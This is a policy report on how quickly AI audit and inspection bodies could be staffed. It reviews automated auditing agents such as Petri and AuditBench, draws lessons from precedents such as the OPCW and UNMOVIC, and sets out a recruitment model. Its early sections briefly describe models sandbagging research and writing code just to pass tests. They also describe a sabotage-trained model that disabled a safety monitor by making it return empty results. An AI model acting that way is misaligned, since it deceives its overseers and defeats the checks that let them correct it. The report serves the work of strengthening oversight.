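The scenarios also have to be convincing. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This raised the average "realism win rate", a measure of how well its transcripts pass for real ones, from 4.6% to 32.8%. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a filter for unrealistic behaviour and better instructions led to a median drop of 47.3% in signs that Claude models recognised the tests. But the changes also made some temptations less obvious, and several models seem to have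 missed them. A lower rate of bad behaviour can therefore mean that the test has stopped measuring how models respond to temptation.

Researchers usually measure detection rates by training a fault into a model and asking an AI agent to find it. The first three rows of the table describe agents that Anthropic published in 2025. The last row comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which used its own 56 models with hidden behaviours.

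| Agent | Task | Result | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation builder | Write a test that separates models with a planted behaviour from those without it | Worked in 88% of runs | Choosing the behaviour, and testing for subtle or rare ones |
| Red-teaming agent | Find planted behaviours without knowing what they are | Found 7 of 10 | Reviewing many suspicious transcripts |
| Investigator | Find the hidden aim that Marks and colleagues set human teams to find | 13% of attempts; 42% after pooling many investigations | Confirming the answer |
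| AuditBench agent | Find a model's hidden behaviour, with up to ten guesses | About 37% with conversation alone; over 50% with the best tools | Ruling out wrong guesses |

These agents would miss too much to work alone. The investigator often fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. In AuditBench, agents sometimes tried a useful tool only five or ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. A commenter on Anthropic's work pointed out that its agents missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, sandbagging on research and writing code just to pass particular tests. Newer models would probably do better, but an auditor should measure that before relying on them.

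False alarms are harder to assess. AuditBench counts an investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, so a successful agent may still leave a person with nine wrong guesses to rule out. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so these results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced signs of misalignment where there was none, and that agents could waste time following them up.

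AI judges are also somewhat inconsistent. In preliminary experiments with Petri, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts by hand and doesn't consider Petri a substitute for careful human review.

METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day. Language models and keyword searches then flag possible cheating, and several people check the flagged runs. With this review, repairs and restarts, the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

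### How many people the tools could save

If tools halve the hours that auditors spend on testing and reading transcripts but save no time elsewhere, the total time saved depends on what share of the job those tasks take up. The shares below are all assumptions.

| Work | Assumed share of an annual audit | Assumed share of a model evaluation | Effect of tools |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Testing and transcript review | 30% | 70% | Halved |
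| Interviews | 25% | 5% | None |
| Planning and negotiating access | 15% | 10% | None |
| Judging findings, writing and sign-off | 30% | 15% | None |

The middle estimate for eight developers was 576 person-weeks of audits and 960 of evaluations, which would take 51 people. The tools would cut audit work by 15%, to about 490 person-weeks, and evaluation work by 35%, to 624. The total of 1,114 would take about 37 people, a reduction of 27%. If checking the tools' output used up a quarter of the time saved, the work would take about 41 people. If testing and transcript review took no human time, the remaining work would still take 23 people.

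Automation saves much less in a compliance audit of the kind Illinois will require, where the headcount for eight audits would fall only from 19 to 16. It saves more in evaluations, which helps because evaluation specialists are the hardest people to recruit. But checking an AI agent's analysis takes much of the same expertise, so a firm couldn't simply replace those specialists with beginners. It would also have to set aside some transcripts for trainees to read themselves, or they might never learn to spot the agent's mistakes.

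Regulators may prefer more testing to fewer auditors. If they required evaluations of two models per developer instead of one, the work would take about 58 people even with the tools, more than the original 51. This may be a good use of the time saved, but it means automation alone probably won't end the shortage.

### The risk of shared blind spots

An AI auditor may overlook the same faults as the model it examines, especially if one company made both. Petri's first tests found some evidence of bias. As a judge, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models were closer to theirs. METR faced a more worrying version of this problem in the Hugging Face investigation, when it used an OpenAI model that might have lied to it.

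Relying on a developer's AI also gives that developer more influence over the audit. In its June evaluation, METR needed OpenAI to provide GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change the evaluation's conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If an auditor's analysis tools also come from the company under audit, the auditor could lose access to both the evidence and the tools in a dispute.

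Auditors could use models from several companies, which makes favouritism easier to notice. Petri 2.0's published results use judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran alignment evaluations on each other's public models. But the judges may still share a weakness, and all three companies are likely to face audits themselves. For the most sensitive work, auditors could run open models on their own computers, though these models are somewhat less capable.

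It also matters who controls the tools. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as neutral. The UK AI Security Institute already relies on Petri for much of its testing for research sabotage. Meridian's control should reduce Anthropic's influence, but Petri still needs AI models to play the customer and the judge.

Auditors can plant test cases to check whether an AI reader works. Anthropic has published transcripts from a model trained to commit sabotage. When someone asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it made the monitor return empty results, so the monitor no longer detected anything. An auditor could mix transcripts like this with a developer's real ones and see whether the AI reader flags them. If it flagged 18 out of 20, its true detection rate for such cases could plausibly be between about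 68% and 99%. Its rate for natural faults might be lower. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how a behaviour was planted dramatically changed how hard it was to find.

A person can also repeat part of the tool's work. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 transcripts and reports no problems, and an auditor then reads 300 of them at random and finds none either. The auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the transcripts contain a problem the auditor would recognise, but that could still mean nearly 100 bad transcripts. Reading the sample takes 50 hours at ten minutes per transcript, which is practical in most audits but not enough to reliably find a rare act of sabotage.

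These checks matter most when a tool finds nothing. If a tool reports that a model disabled a safety monitor, a person can confirm it by reading the transcript, whoever made the tool. A report that 10,000 transcripts are clean gives the auditor nothing specific to confirm. An auditor who signs off based only on that report is trusting the tool's maker, which may be the company under audit.

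## How quickly other inspection bodies were built

Good tools might cut the 51 auditors in the middle estimate to about 41, but someone would still have to recruit and train them. The international inspectorate for chemical weapons had more than 100 inspectors ready within five months of starting to train them, but it took four years to start the training. Several other inspection bodies have also spent longer waiting for a law, a treaty or permission to enter than training inspectors.

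### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have. States signed it in January 1993, and the next month a preparatory commission started to set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The commission had to write job descriptions and inspection procedures, equip a laboratory and plan a computer system for secret documents. It couldn't know when inspectors would start work, because the convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. The 65th ratification came at the end of October 1996, which set the date as April 29, 1997.

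Training began on January 12. According to OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), 148 candidates took a 20-week course, much of it in 14 countries, including China, India and Russia. Only a few candidates had any experience of chemical weapons, so the OPCW depended on the few governments that had made them or prepared to defend against them. Some of the teaching therefore came from states that the inspectors would later have to check. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997) dates the first inspection to June 1, exactly 20 weeks after the course began.

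The OPCW could not at first hire 24 of the 135 people who finished its inspector course, because only citizens of member states could serve and their countries hadn't ratified the convention when it took effect. It hired the other 111 at once and 14 of the 24 later that year, according to OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) records that 32 trainees had to leave before the last module, a set of trial inspections at real sites, to prepare for duty in the United States in late June.

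The OPCW's new inspectors had more work than expected. Planners had assumed that three countries, including Russia, would declare chemical weapons. By December 1997, Russia hadn't yet joined the convention, but eight other countries had declared either weapons or past production. The convention allowed six months for the first inspection of each weapons site, and the OPCW largely met that deadline. By the end of the year, about 126 inspectors and assistants had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries.

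In May 1997 the OPCW advertised for a second group of inspectors. It received up to 1,500 applications, according to OPCW (1998), and chose about 80 people. They finished their course on May 29, 1998, a year after the advertisement. Training took less than five months of that year, and recruitment took the rest. Feakes (1999), in *The Future BTWC Organisation*, counted 209 inspectors in 1998, against a planned 211, so the inspectorate was close to full strength within two years after training began.

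The OPCW might have hired faster with steadier funding. Member states paid late in 1997, and by the time the money came, the organisation had too few personnel staff to recruit quickly. It ended the year with 36.1 million guilders of its 88.8 million budget unspent, and more than half of the surplus was in the inspectorate. Poor forecasts explain part of the surplus, since nobody had budgeted for such inspections before. But a new agency also needs recruiters before it needs inspectors, which is easy to overlook when the focus is on inspector numbers.

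Feakes, who worked at the OPCW during this period, put the average cost of training an inspector at about 97,560 guilders, or $49,000. Recruiting and settling a new member of staff could cost about $32,000 more. Inspectors also needed a lot of support and made up less than half of the staff. Twenty-one people worked in shifts just to plan inspections and travel. In the first 18 months, governments sent in 24,357 pages of declarations and related material, 93% of them classified. Staff had to process everything on paper because the computer system hadn't received its final security certification. An AI inspectorate would handle material at least as sensitive, so its secure systems could easily take longer to build than its first inspectors take to train.

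In 1998, inspectors spent 16,927 days on 261 inspections. That is roughly 100 days per inspector, allowing for the second group's arrival mid-year. They spent nearly three-quarters of those days in the United States, mostly watching the government destroy its own weapons. The government had agreed to the work and wanted it to succeed, so this was a fairly easy start for new inspectors.

There is little evidence of how well the new inspectors did their job. They met their deadlines and found errors in what governments had declared, but this doesn't show how much they missed. Having experienced inspectors repeat some of the inspections would have been a good check, but the OPCW had no experienced inspectors in 1997. It did show some selectivity when it appointed the first 114 inspectors and assistants, keeping another seven eligible trainees on probation.

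Later classes were much smaller and their courses shorter. Twenty people trained for seven weeks in early 2004 and nine more for six weeks at the end of that year, which brought the inspectorate to 173, according to OPCW (2004). Tight budgets were the main reason for the cut. The OPCW thought it could manage because each new inspector would join a team with highly experienced colleagues, which hadn't been possible in 1997. Even so, about 100 staff helped teach the seven-week course, and many prepared their lectures outside working hours. By 2021 the course had lengthened to 12 weeks, for a class of ten, according to OPCW (2021).

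A new inspectorate therefore can't realistically train its first class in six or seven weeks. The OPCW's first class needed 20 weeks, even though its members had years of experience in a related job. The shorter courses relied on an existing inspectorate to finish the training.

### Iraq: a roster waiting for access

The UN Security Council created UNMOVIC on December 17, 1999 to look for banned weapons in Iraq, where no inspectors had worked for a year. Iraq kept it out for almost three more years. UNMOVIC used the time to train people, according to UN News' *UN weapons inspections teams ready to work in Iraq if Baghdad cooperates*.

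UNMOVIC kept a small permanent staff in New York and built a roster of outside experts who had taken its course and could join an inspection later. The first course ran in the summer of 2000, and the early ones lasted about a month, typically with 50 to 60 people. The roster grew from 23 names in December 2000 (UNMOVIC 2000) to 180 by November 2001 (UNMOVIC 2001) and about 230 by March 2002 (UNMOVIC 2002), an average of about 14 people a month. The professional staff at headquarters grew only from 43 to 46 between December 2000 and November 2001.

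A month was enough because the recruits already knew about missiles, chemistry or biology and mainly had to learn how to inspect. While UNMOVIC waited, more than 80 people from the roster also took specialised courses, and some headquarters staff trained as chief inspectors.

UNMOVIC's inspectors started work in Iraq only 19 days after the Security Council strengthened their powers on November 8, 2002. Its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) describes more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites over the next three months, all without notice. At the end of February, UNMOVIC had 84 inspectors in Iraq. By then it had trained 380 people, including 49 headquarters staff, so it had about four trained outside experts for every inspector in the country. Some of those not in Iraq were between tours, and others had just finished the latest course, which lasted less than three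 weeks. But a roster always includes people who have the wrong speciality for the current task or can't leave their regular jobs, so anyone planning one should expect to train several times as many people as they need at any one time.

UNMOVIC was also funded and staffed in ways that could help an AI inspectorate. UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* explains that its money came from a small share of Iraq's oil exports. Iraq therefore paid for the inspections, but it didn't choose the inspectors or negotiate their fee. UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, whereas its predecessor, UNSCOM, had relied heavily on staff lent by governments. Critics had accused UNSCOM of helping Western intelligence agencies, so direct employment was partly meant to restore trust. AI inspectors on loan from a developer or a rival government would face similar suspicion.

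Training couldn't help inspectors much when witnesses refused interviews. UNMOVIC asked 28 people to give interviews in Baghdad without Iraqi observers. At first all of them refused, and three agreed after talks with the government. AI auditors would have the same difficulty if their witnesses feared losing their jobs.

The quality of UNMOVIC's work is easier to judge than that of most inspectorates because others later searched the same country. Its inspectors discovered some empty chemical munitions, and its experts concluded that one of Iraq's declared missiles exceeded the permitted range. But they found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) points out that Iraq had never properly accounted for its old weapons, so many governments suspected that the inspectors had missed them. After the invasion in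 March 2003, a US-led team searched for more than a year and didn't find stockpiles either. This supports the inspectors' findings, though it doesn't show that they would have found well-hidden weapons if there had been any.

### Nuclear tests: training for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion, but it has no right to send inspectors to the site until the treaty takes effect.

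The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) trains part-time inspectors, mostly scientists and engineers whom governments nominate and who keep their ordinary jobs. In a real inspection, a team of up to 40 inspectors would search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Trainees practised a full inspection in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014. The Jordan exercise lasted five weeks, and one team played the country under inspection and tried to protect its secrets.

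This is a cheap way to be ready for a treaty that may never take effect. But in the six years between the two exercises, many participants could have changed jobs or forgotten what they learned. Such a gap is a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for geologists, because AI evaluation methods can change within months. A part-time AI roster would need short refresher exercises at least once a year, and its members would need to do similar work in between.

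### Two schemes with too few assessors

Civilian schemes can face long delays even when the task is better defined. In January 2020 the US Department of Defense published the first version of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Many contractors that handle sensitive defence information would have to pass an assessment by an authorised private firm. The department simplified the scheme in 2021 but didn't finish the main rule until October 2024, so the firms couldn't start issuing the required certificates until January 2025. Under the timetable adopted in 2025, outside assessments become a common condition of new contracts from November 2026.

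The department estimated that 76,598 contractors would need an outside assessment. In late 2025, fewer than 100 firms were authorised to do these assessments. Certificates last three years, so even 100 firms would eventually each have to assess about 255 contractors a year, or roughly five a week. Some firms are large enough to do that, but many aren't.

Potential assessors had plenty of notice but good reasons to wait, because a firm that hired people in 2020 would have had to pay them for years while the government rewrote the rules. Each firm must also pass a security assessment by a government team before it can assess anyone else, and that team has limited time. Before the final rule took effect, the department let authorised firms assess volunteer contractors jointly with government assessors. This gave some early entrants paid work and supervision, and gave the contractors an early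 result that could later count towards a certificate. An AI agency could use almost the same arrangement.

The European Union made a different mistake with its Medical Device Regulation, which became law in May 2017. Makers of most higher-risk devices must have them assessed by a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that a national authority has approved to do this work. More than 50 notified bodies already worked under the old rules, so the EU didn't have to create a profession, but each one needed new approval under stricter standards. The first, BSI in the UK, was approved in January 2019, and by January 2023 only 36 had been approved.

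Manufacturers had to get new certificates too. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Many manufacturers added to the delay by applying late or sending incomplete files. The EU had already postponed the regulation by a year during the pandemic, and in March 2023 it extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Patients kept access to devices that might otherwise have left the market, but many of those devices will have gone years longer without the law's stricter checks.

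A state that licenses AI verification organisations slowly but sets a firm date for compulsory audits may have to choose between stopping a developer from releasing models and letting it carry on without an audit. Most legislators would probably choose the second, as the EU did. Approving firms provisionally and closely supervising their first few audits would be less tidy, but would let more of them start work before the deadline.

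### Government AI teams

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest precedent for staffing an AI inspectorate. It began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. When the chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. The taskforce became an institute in November 2023 and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, when it published its first test results for five models. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff.

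Few public bodies have hired AI researchers as quickly as the institute did. It had funding from the start, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, which helped him hire faster than government usually does. The institute recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford early on, which made it easier to attract others. It also signed agreements with outside evaluation groups so that testing could begin before it had a full team. It advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, very high for the civil service but less than half of METR's top offer.

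Published headcounts don't show how many people left and had to be replaced. Turnover is likely to be a problem for any institute whose staff could earn several times as much at a developer. There is also little public evidence on the quality of testing, and nobody has published a comparison of what new and experienced testers find in the same model.

The institute also didn't have to wait for legal powers, because developers let it in voluntarily. Its growth is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a body with a right of entry could start, because Parliament would have to define that right and a developer could challenge it in court.

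The EU AI Office is an example of the legal route. The European Commission set it up in January 2024, and it started work that June with plans for about 140 staff. By 2025 it had more than 125. This was quick, partly because the Commission moved existing teams into the office. Many of the staff are lawyers, policy officials and people who promote AI research and adoption, and only one unit concentrates on AI safety. In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help evaluating risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which suggests that it didn't expect to recruit all the testers it needed.

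The EU AI Office could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after the makers' legal duties began. The office could use that time to hire people and talk to the companies. Legislators elsewhere could copy this staged start if the agency has a recruitment budget from the first day. If the money arrives together with the powers, the agency will spend its first year advertising jobs, as the OPCW did in 1997.

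### What carries over to AI

The OPCW is the most tempting precedent for building an AI inspection body quickly, but its recruitment records show why AI inspectors would be harder to find. For its second group of inspectors, the organisation wanted 39 chemical industry specialists and 40 weapons and munitions specialists, with the same pay and training course. By May 1997 it had shortlisted 48 people for the industry posts. For the munitions posts, it had nine people on a reserve list, 13 more to interview, and little hope of filling the remaining posts without help from governments.

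The OPCW recruited its industry specialists from a very large labour market, so it could require at least six years of hands-on work in chemical plants, exclude time spent in sales or management, and still expect enough applicants. Its munitions specialists had usually learned their trade in the armed forces or weapons programmes of a few countries. Security assessors and governance examiners are more like the industry specialists, while frontier AI evaluators are more like the munitions specialists, because much of the relevant experience exists only inside a handful of companies.

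The OPCW did fill its second class of inspectors, and governments forwarded the vacancy notices. The inspector posts it advertised in 1997 paid about $53,000 to $68,000 a year after tax, roughly twice that in today's money, which looks modest by AI standards. A government may be glad to lend an explosives expert to an international body for a few years, but an AI company has much less reason to part with a good researcher, and the researcher has more to lose by going.

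The OPCW also had a stable subject to teach, chemistry, and most of what an inspector learned in 1997 was still true in 2004. AI course material would go out of date much faster, though the work of updating it looks manageable. The OPCW spent 570 staff-days developing its seven-week course in 2004. Rewriting a third of a similar course every year would take an AI school about 190 staff-days, or most of one person's working year. Finding someone who knows the new methods and has time to teach them would be harder than paying for the updates.

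More encouragingly, the OPCW started inspections before all its rules were settled. When the convention took effect, the preparatory commission's final report still contained 63 paragraphs of unresolved issues, including how dilute a chemical had to be before a country could leave it out of its declaration. The inspectors had enough agreed procedures for the most urgent sites, and member states argued about the rest for years. AI auditors also lack a complete standard, but they may not need one to start on narrower tasks, such as checking whether a developer has kept its own safety promises.

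UNMOVIC's roster would suit specialists needed only occasionally for AI inspections, such as biologists and hardware experts. It would work less well for frontier evaluators, many of whom work for the companies under inspection. An agency could still recruit from universities and government institutes, but it would have to pay those employers enough to release staff at short notice. CMMC is a better guide to lighter compliance audits, where assessors compare a company's practice with a written list. The main danger there is that nobody hires before the law is certain.

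The table separates the time each body spent waiting for legal authority or access from the time it spent recruiting and training. The two periods often overlapped, so the columns can't be added to get the total time.

| Body | Mandate | First trainees or staff | First real work | Size reached | Waiting for authority or access | Recruiting, training or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Convention signed January 1993 | January 1997 | June 1997 | 209 inspectors in 1998 | Just over 4 years | Just under 2 years, for two groups |
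| UNMOVIC | December 1999 | Summer 2000 | November 2002 | About 330 outside experts trained and 84 inspectors in Iraq by February 2003 | Almost 3 years | Almost 2 years for a roster of 180 |
| CTBTO inspectors | Treaty opened September 1996 | Part-time trainees; full exercises in 2008 and 2014 | None | Enough for exercises with teams of up to 40 | 30 years so far | Continuous, because people leave the roster |
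| CMMC assessors | January 2020 | 2020 | January 2025 | Fewer than 100 authorised firms in late 2025 | Almost 5 years | Firms hired slowly while the rules were uncertain |
| EU medical device assessors | May 2017 | Existing assessment bodies | 2019 | 36 approved bodies in January 2023 | 20 months until the first approval | Over 5 years to approve 36 bodies |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | Summer 2023 | Early 2024 | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | None, because access was voluntary | About 1 year for the first 30 |
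| EU AI Office | January 2024 | June 2024 | Power to fine from August 2026 | Over 125 staff of all kinds in 2025 | About 2.5 years for full powers | About 1 year, partly by transfer |

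## How quickly an international agency could train an inspectorate

With money and permission to enter, an international AI agency could probably send a first team to a few cooperative developers within 9 to 18 months. A full inspectorate of 150 people would probably take four or five years. Governments have so far agreed only to explore the idea, and the United States and China have not agreed even to that.

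### What exists across borders

No worldwide body has the right to inspect an AI developer. The nearest thing to a shared technical service is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links public institutes that test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK became its coordinator after a meeting in San Diego, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

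The network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In the second, members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, and the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) mentions leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the problems covered. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). AISI names participants from nine of the ten members, all except the United States.

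People from nine administrations therefore have some practice in agreeing on a test and running it together. Inspectors would need to do this before any government accepted an unfavourable result. But the participants were testing models, and didn't have to search a company's records or question staff whose employer wanted to hide something.

The United Nations has concentrated on science and diplomacy. In August 2025, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The panel's 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026, and China's own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). China isn't in the testing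 network, so an agency that grew out of the network alone might soon face a rival with different methods.

The joint statement that nearly 30 countries backed is almost certainly the one Norway and Finland launched on September 21. Its first signatories were leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee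 AI development* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India hadn't signed. The UK, France and Japan did sign the later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), dated November 9, along with six other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and recognise a role for the network in making results comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress-test results. An inspectors' school could teach from it. The promise on access is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements,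 so a company could claim that its existing arrangements are good enough.

Neither text contains a staffing figure, a budget or an opening date for an agency. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to establish a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The General Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI for December 15, and the next Global Dialogue follows in May 2027. Even after a quick agreement there, governments would still have to set up the agency and train its inspectors.

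People disagree about whether the United States has to act first. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework for evaluating commercial AI will be very hard to create before a domestic American one. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, thinks mid-sized countries could join with California and use their combined economic weight to persuade the largest companies. Lametti's approach might get inspectors into the companies, but O'Shaughnessy is probably right about the most sensitive material, since the US government can forbid American companies to show it to foreigners.

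The agency could also follow a model other than the IAEA's. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, an essay from the United Nations Foundation, suggests aviation, because people already use AI in daily life much as they use aeroplanes. The International Civil Aviation Organization leaves governments to inspect airlines and audits how well they do it. An AI agency that worked this way could manage with a few dozen auditors. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so other countries would depend on inspections by those two governments, and each of the two would doubt the other's. For findings that both will believe, the agency probably needs its own inspectors.

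### Building the inspectorate in order

A treaty may take effect years after governments sign it, so they should set up a preparatory body before then, with its own budget for recruiters, lawyers and security staff. Governments could create this body when they sign the treaty, or ask the testing network to begin the work now. A body created under a treaty would have steadier money and a clearer mandate. The network could start within months, with people who have already worked together, but China would have no part in writing its methods and might reject them later. A reasonable compromise is for the network to draft the methods and send them to the UN panel for comment before anyone adopts them.

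Next, governments have to decide what inspectors will inspect. A new team could check some of the promises in the Paris Declaration. Developers promise, for example, to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including those in training and internal use. An inspector could ask a company to stop a training run, time how long it takes and look for copies still running. Inspectors could also compare a developer's incident reports with its logs, or repeat a dangerous-capability test on a named model to see whether they get the developer's result.

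A short list like this is easier to negotiate and quicker to teach. But a company could pass every check and still have a dangerous project that the list doesn't cover. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that researchers and evaluators signed in September, favours a much wider scope, including incidents, training, deployment, oversight and safeguards. The agency could begin with the short list if the treaty let its members add tasks by vote. Otherwise every new kind of test might need another ratification, and the models would have changed several times before the process finished.

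The agency would have to borrow its first instructors because it wouldn't have trained any yet. Borrowing thirty experienced evaluators would mean taking an average of three from each member of the network, though the UK, with more than 100 technical staff in its institute, could spare more than most. Secondees are well suited to teaching because they come straight from testing institutes and know the newest methods. Their employers can also go on paying them. Permanent staff take longer to recruit, but their careers depend on the agency, so permanent contracts are best used for the people who choose recruits, assign teams and approve findings.

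Recruits could all attend one academy, or governments could run national courses to a common syllabus. At an academy, future teammates would learn the same methods and get to know each other before a difficult inspection. Sensitive teaching material would also be easier to protect in one building. National schools could teach more people at once, partly in their own languages. But the agency would find it awkward to tell a government that its school was bad.

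Recruits could spend the first 18 weeks of the six-month course described earlier in their own countries, studying statistics, evaluation, security and records, and the last eight weeks together on supervised work. All should take the same blind test before the joint part. The agency could then identify a weak school early from one country's poor results and send instructors there.

Supervised inspections limit the pace of training most. Thirty secondees could supervise only about ten trainees at a time if each team had six secondees and two trainees, or perhaps 15 if each had four secondees and two trainees. A class of 40 would therefore need several rounds. Teams of two supervisors and four trainees would be more practical, because ten teams could take the whole class using 20 secondees, while the other ten prepared the next class. Trainees would get less supervision, so these teams should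 start with simple tasks.

The companies that signed in Paris are obvious hosts for practice inspections. They have agreed to support qualified evaluators but not to train beginners, and the agency would have to negotiate that separately. Friendly hosts also give trainees little experience of obstruction, so at least one exercise should take place at a mock company whose staff have orders to cheat.

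The agency then has to decide who qualifies, and some governments will press it to pass their candidates. The UN Charter puts competence first in hiring UN staff, with due regard for recruiting from as many regions as possible. An AI agency could follow the same rule by reserving training places for each region but keeping one pass mark for everyone. Candidates from countries without a testing institute might need a preparatory course, which would take some time, but less than years of argument over whether some countries' inspectors are less qualified.

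Hiring mainly from the United States and Britain would probably be fastest, but an inspectorate from only a few rich countries might look in the wrong places and would have trouble persuading other countries. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses with Goldberg how differently governments in developing countries and in the few countries that lead AI development see its risks. Hiring more widely would also improve the tests. The network ran an exercise on safety rules in different languages, presumably because testing in English isn't enough, and a native speaker is more likely to notice when a model's answer is subtly harmful.

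Finally, the agency would need a reserve list of specialists it would use only occasionally, such as biologists and chip experts. The UN's inspectors in Iraq had about four trained outside experts for every inspector in the country, so an agency that wants ten specialists available at any time might train 40. Calling on them informally is cheaper, but a university may refuse to lose a lecturer in the middle of term, so it is worth paying employers a retainer to release people who might have to leave within a week.

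### A staffing model

The figures in this model are illustrative. Suppose the agency wants 150 qualified inspectors, close to the earlier estimate of 147 for eight developers with four models each. It begins hiring a new class of 40 every six months. Each class takes six months to hire and six to train, 80% of recruits pass, and 15% of qualified inspectors leave each year.

The number of qualified inspectors, Q, then follows this rule every six months:

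Q(next) = s × Q(now) + p × R

Each class has R = 40 recruits, and a share p = 0.8 of them pass, so it adds 32 inspectors. The variable s is the share of existing inspectors who stay for another six months. If 85% stay for a year, s is the square root of 0.85, or about 0.922.

The first 32 inspectors qualify at month 12. At month 18 the agency has 0.922 × 32 + 32 = 61.5 inspectors, and at month 24 it has 0.922 × 61.5 + 32 = 88.7. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for an agency that loses 30% of its inspectors a year, where s is about 0.837.

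| Month | Inspectors if 15% leave each year | Inspectors if 30% leave each year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 32 | 32 |
| 18 | 62 | 59 |
| 24 | 89 | 81 |
| 30 | 114 | 100 |
| 36 | 137 | 116 |
| 42 | 158 | 129 |
| 48 | 178 | 140 |
| 54 | 196 | 149 |
| 60 | 213 | 157 |

The agency passes 150 inspectors at month 42 if 15% leave each year, and at month 60 if 30% do. At the higher rate, it needs nine classes instead of six, and 131 of the 288 people who have qualified by month 60 have already left.

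Departures also limit how large the agency can grow. With 32 new inspectors every six months, it levels off at about 410 inspectors if 15% leave each year and about 196 if 30% leave. If more than about 38% left each year, it would never reach 150 at the same rate of recruitment.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The secondees in the last two rows arrive at month 6 and count as qualified inspectors.

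| Change to the model | Month at which it passes 150 if 15% leave | If 30% leave |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 42 | 60 |
| 60 recruits in every class | 30 | 36 |
| 80 recruits in every class | 24 | 24 |
| 40 recruits in the first two classes, then 60 | 36 | 36 |
| 60% pass instead of 80% | 60 | Never; levels off at 147 |
| Six more months to hire or train each class | 48 | 66 |
| 30 secondees who leave at the same rate as other inspectors | 36 | 54 |
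| 30 secondees who all go home after two years | 42 | 60 |

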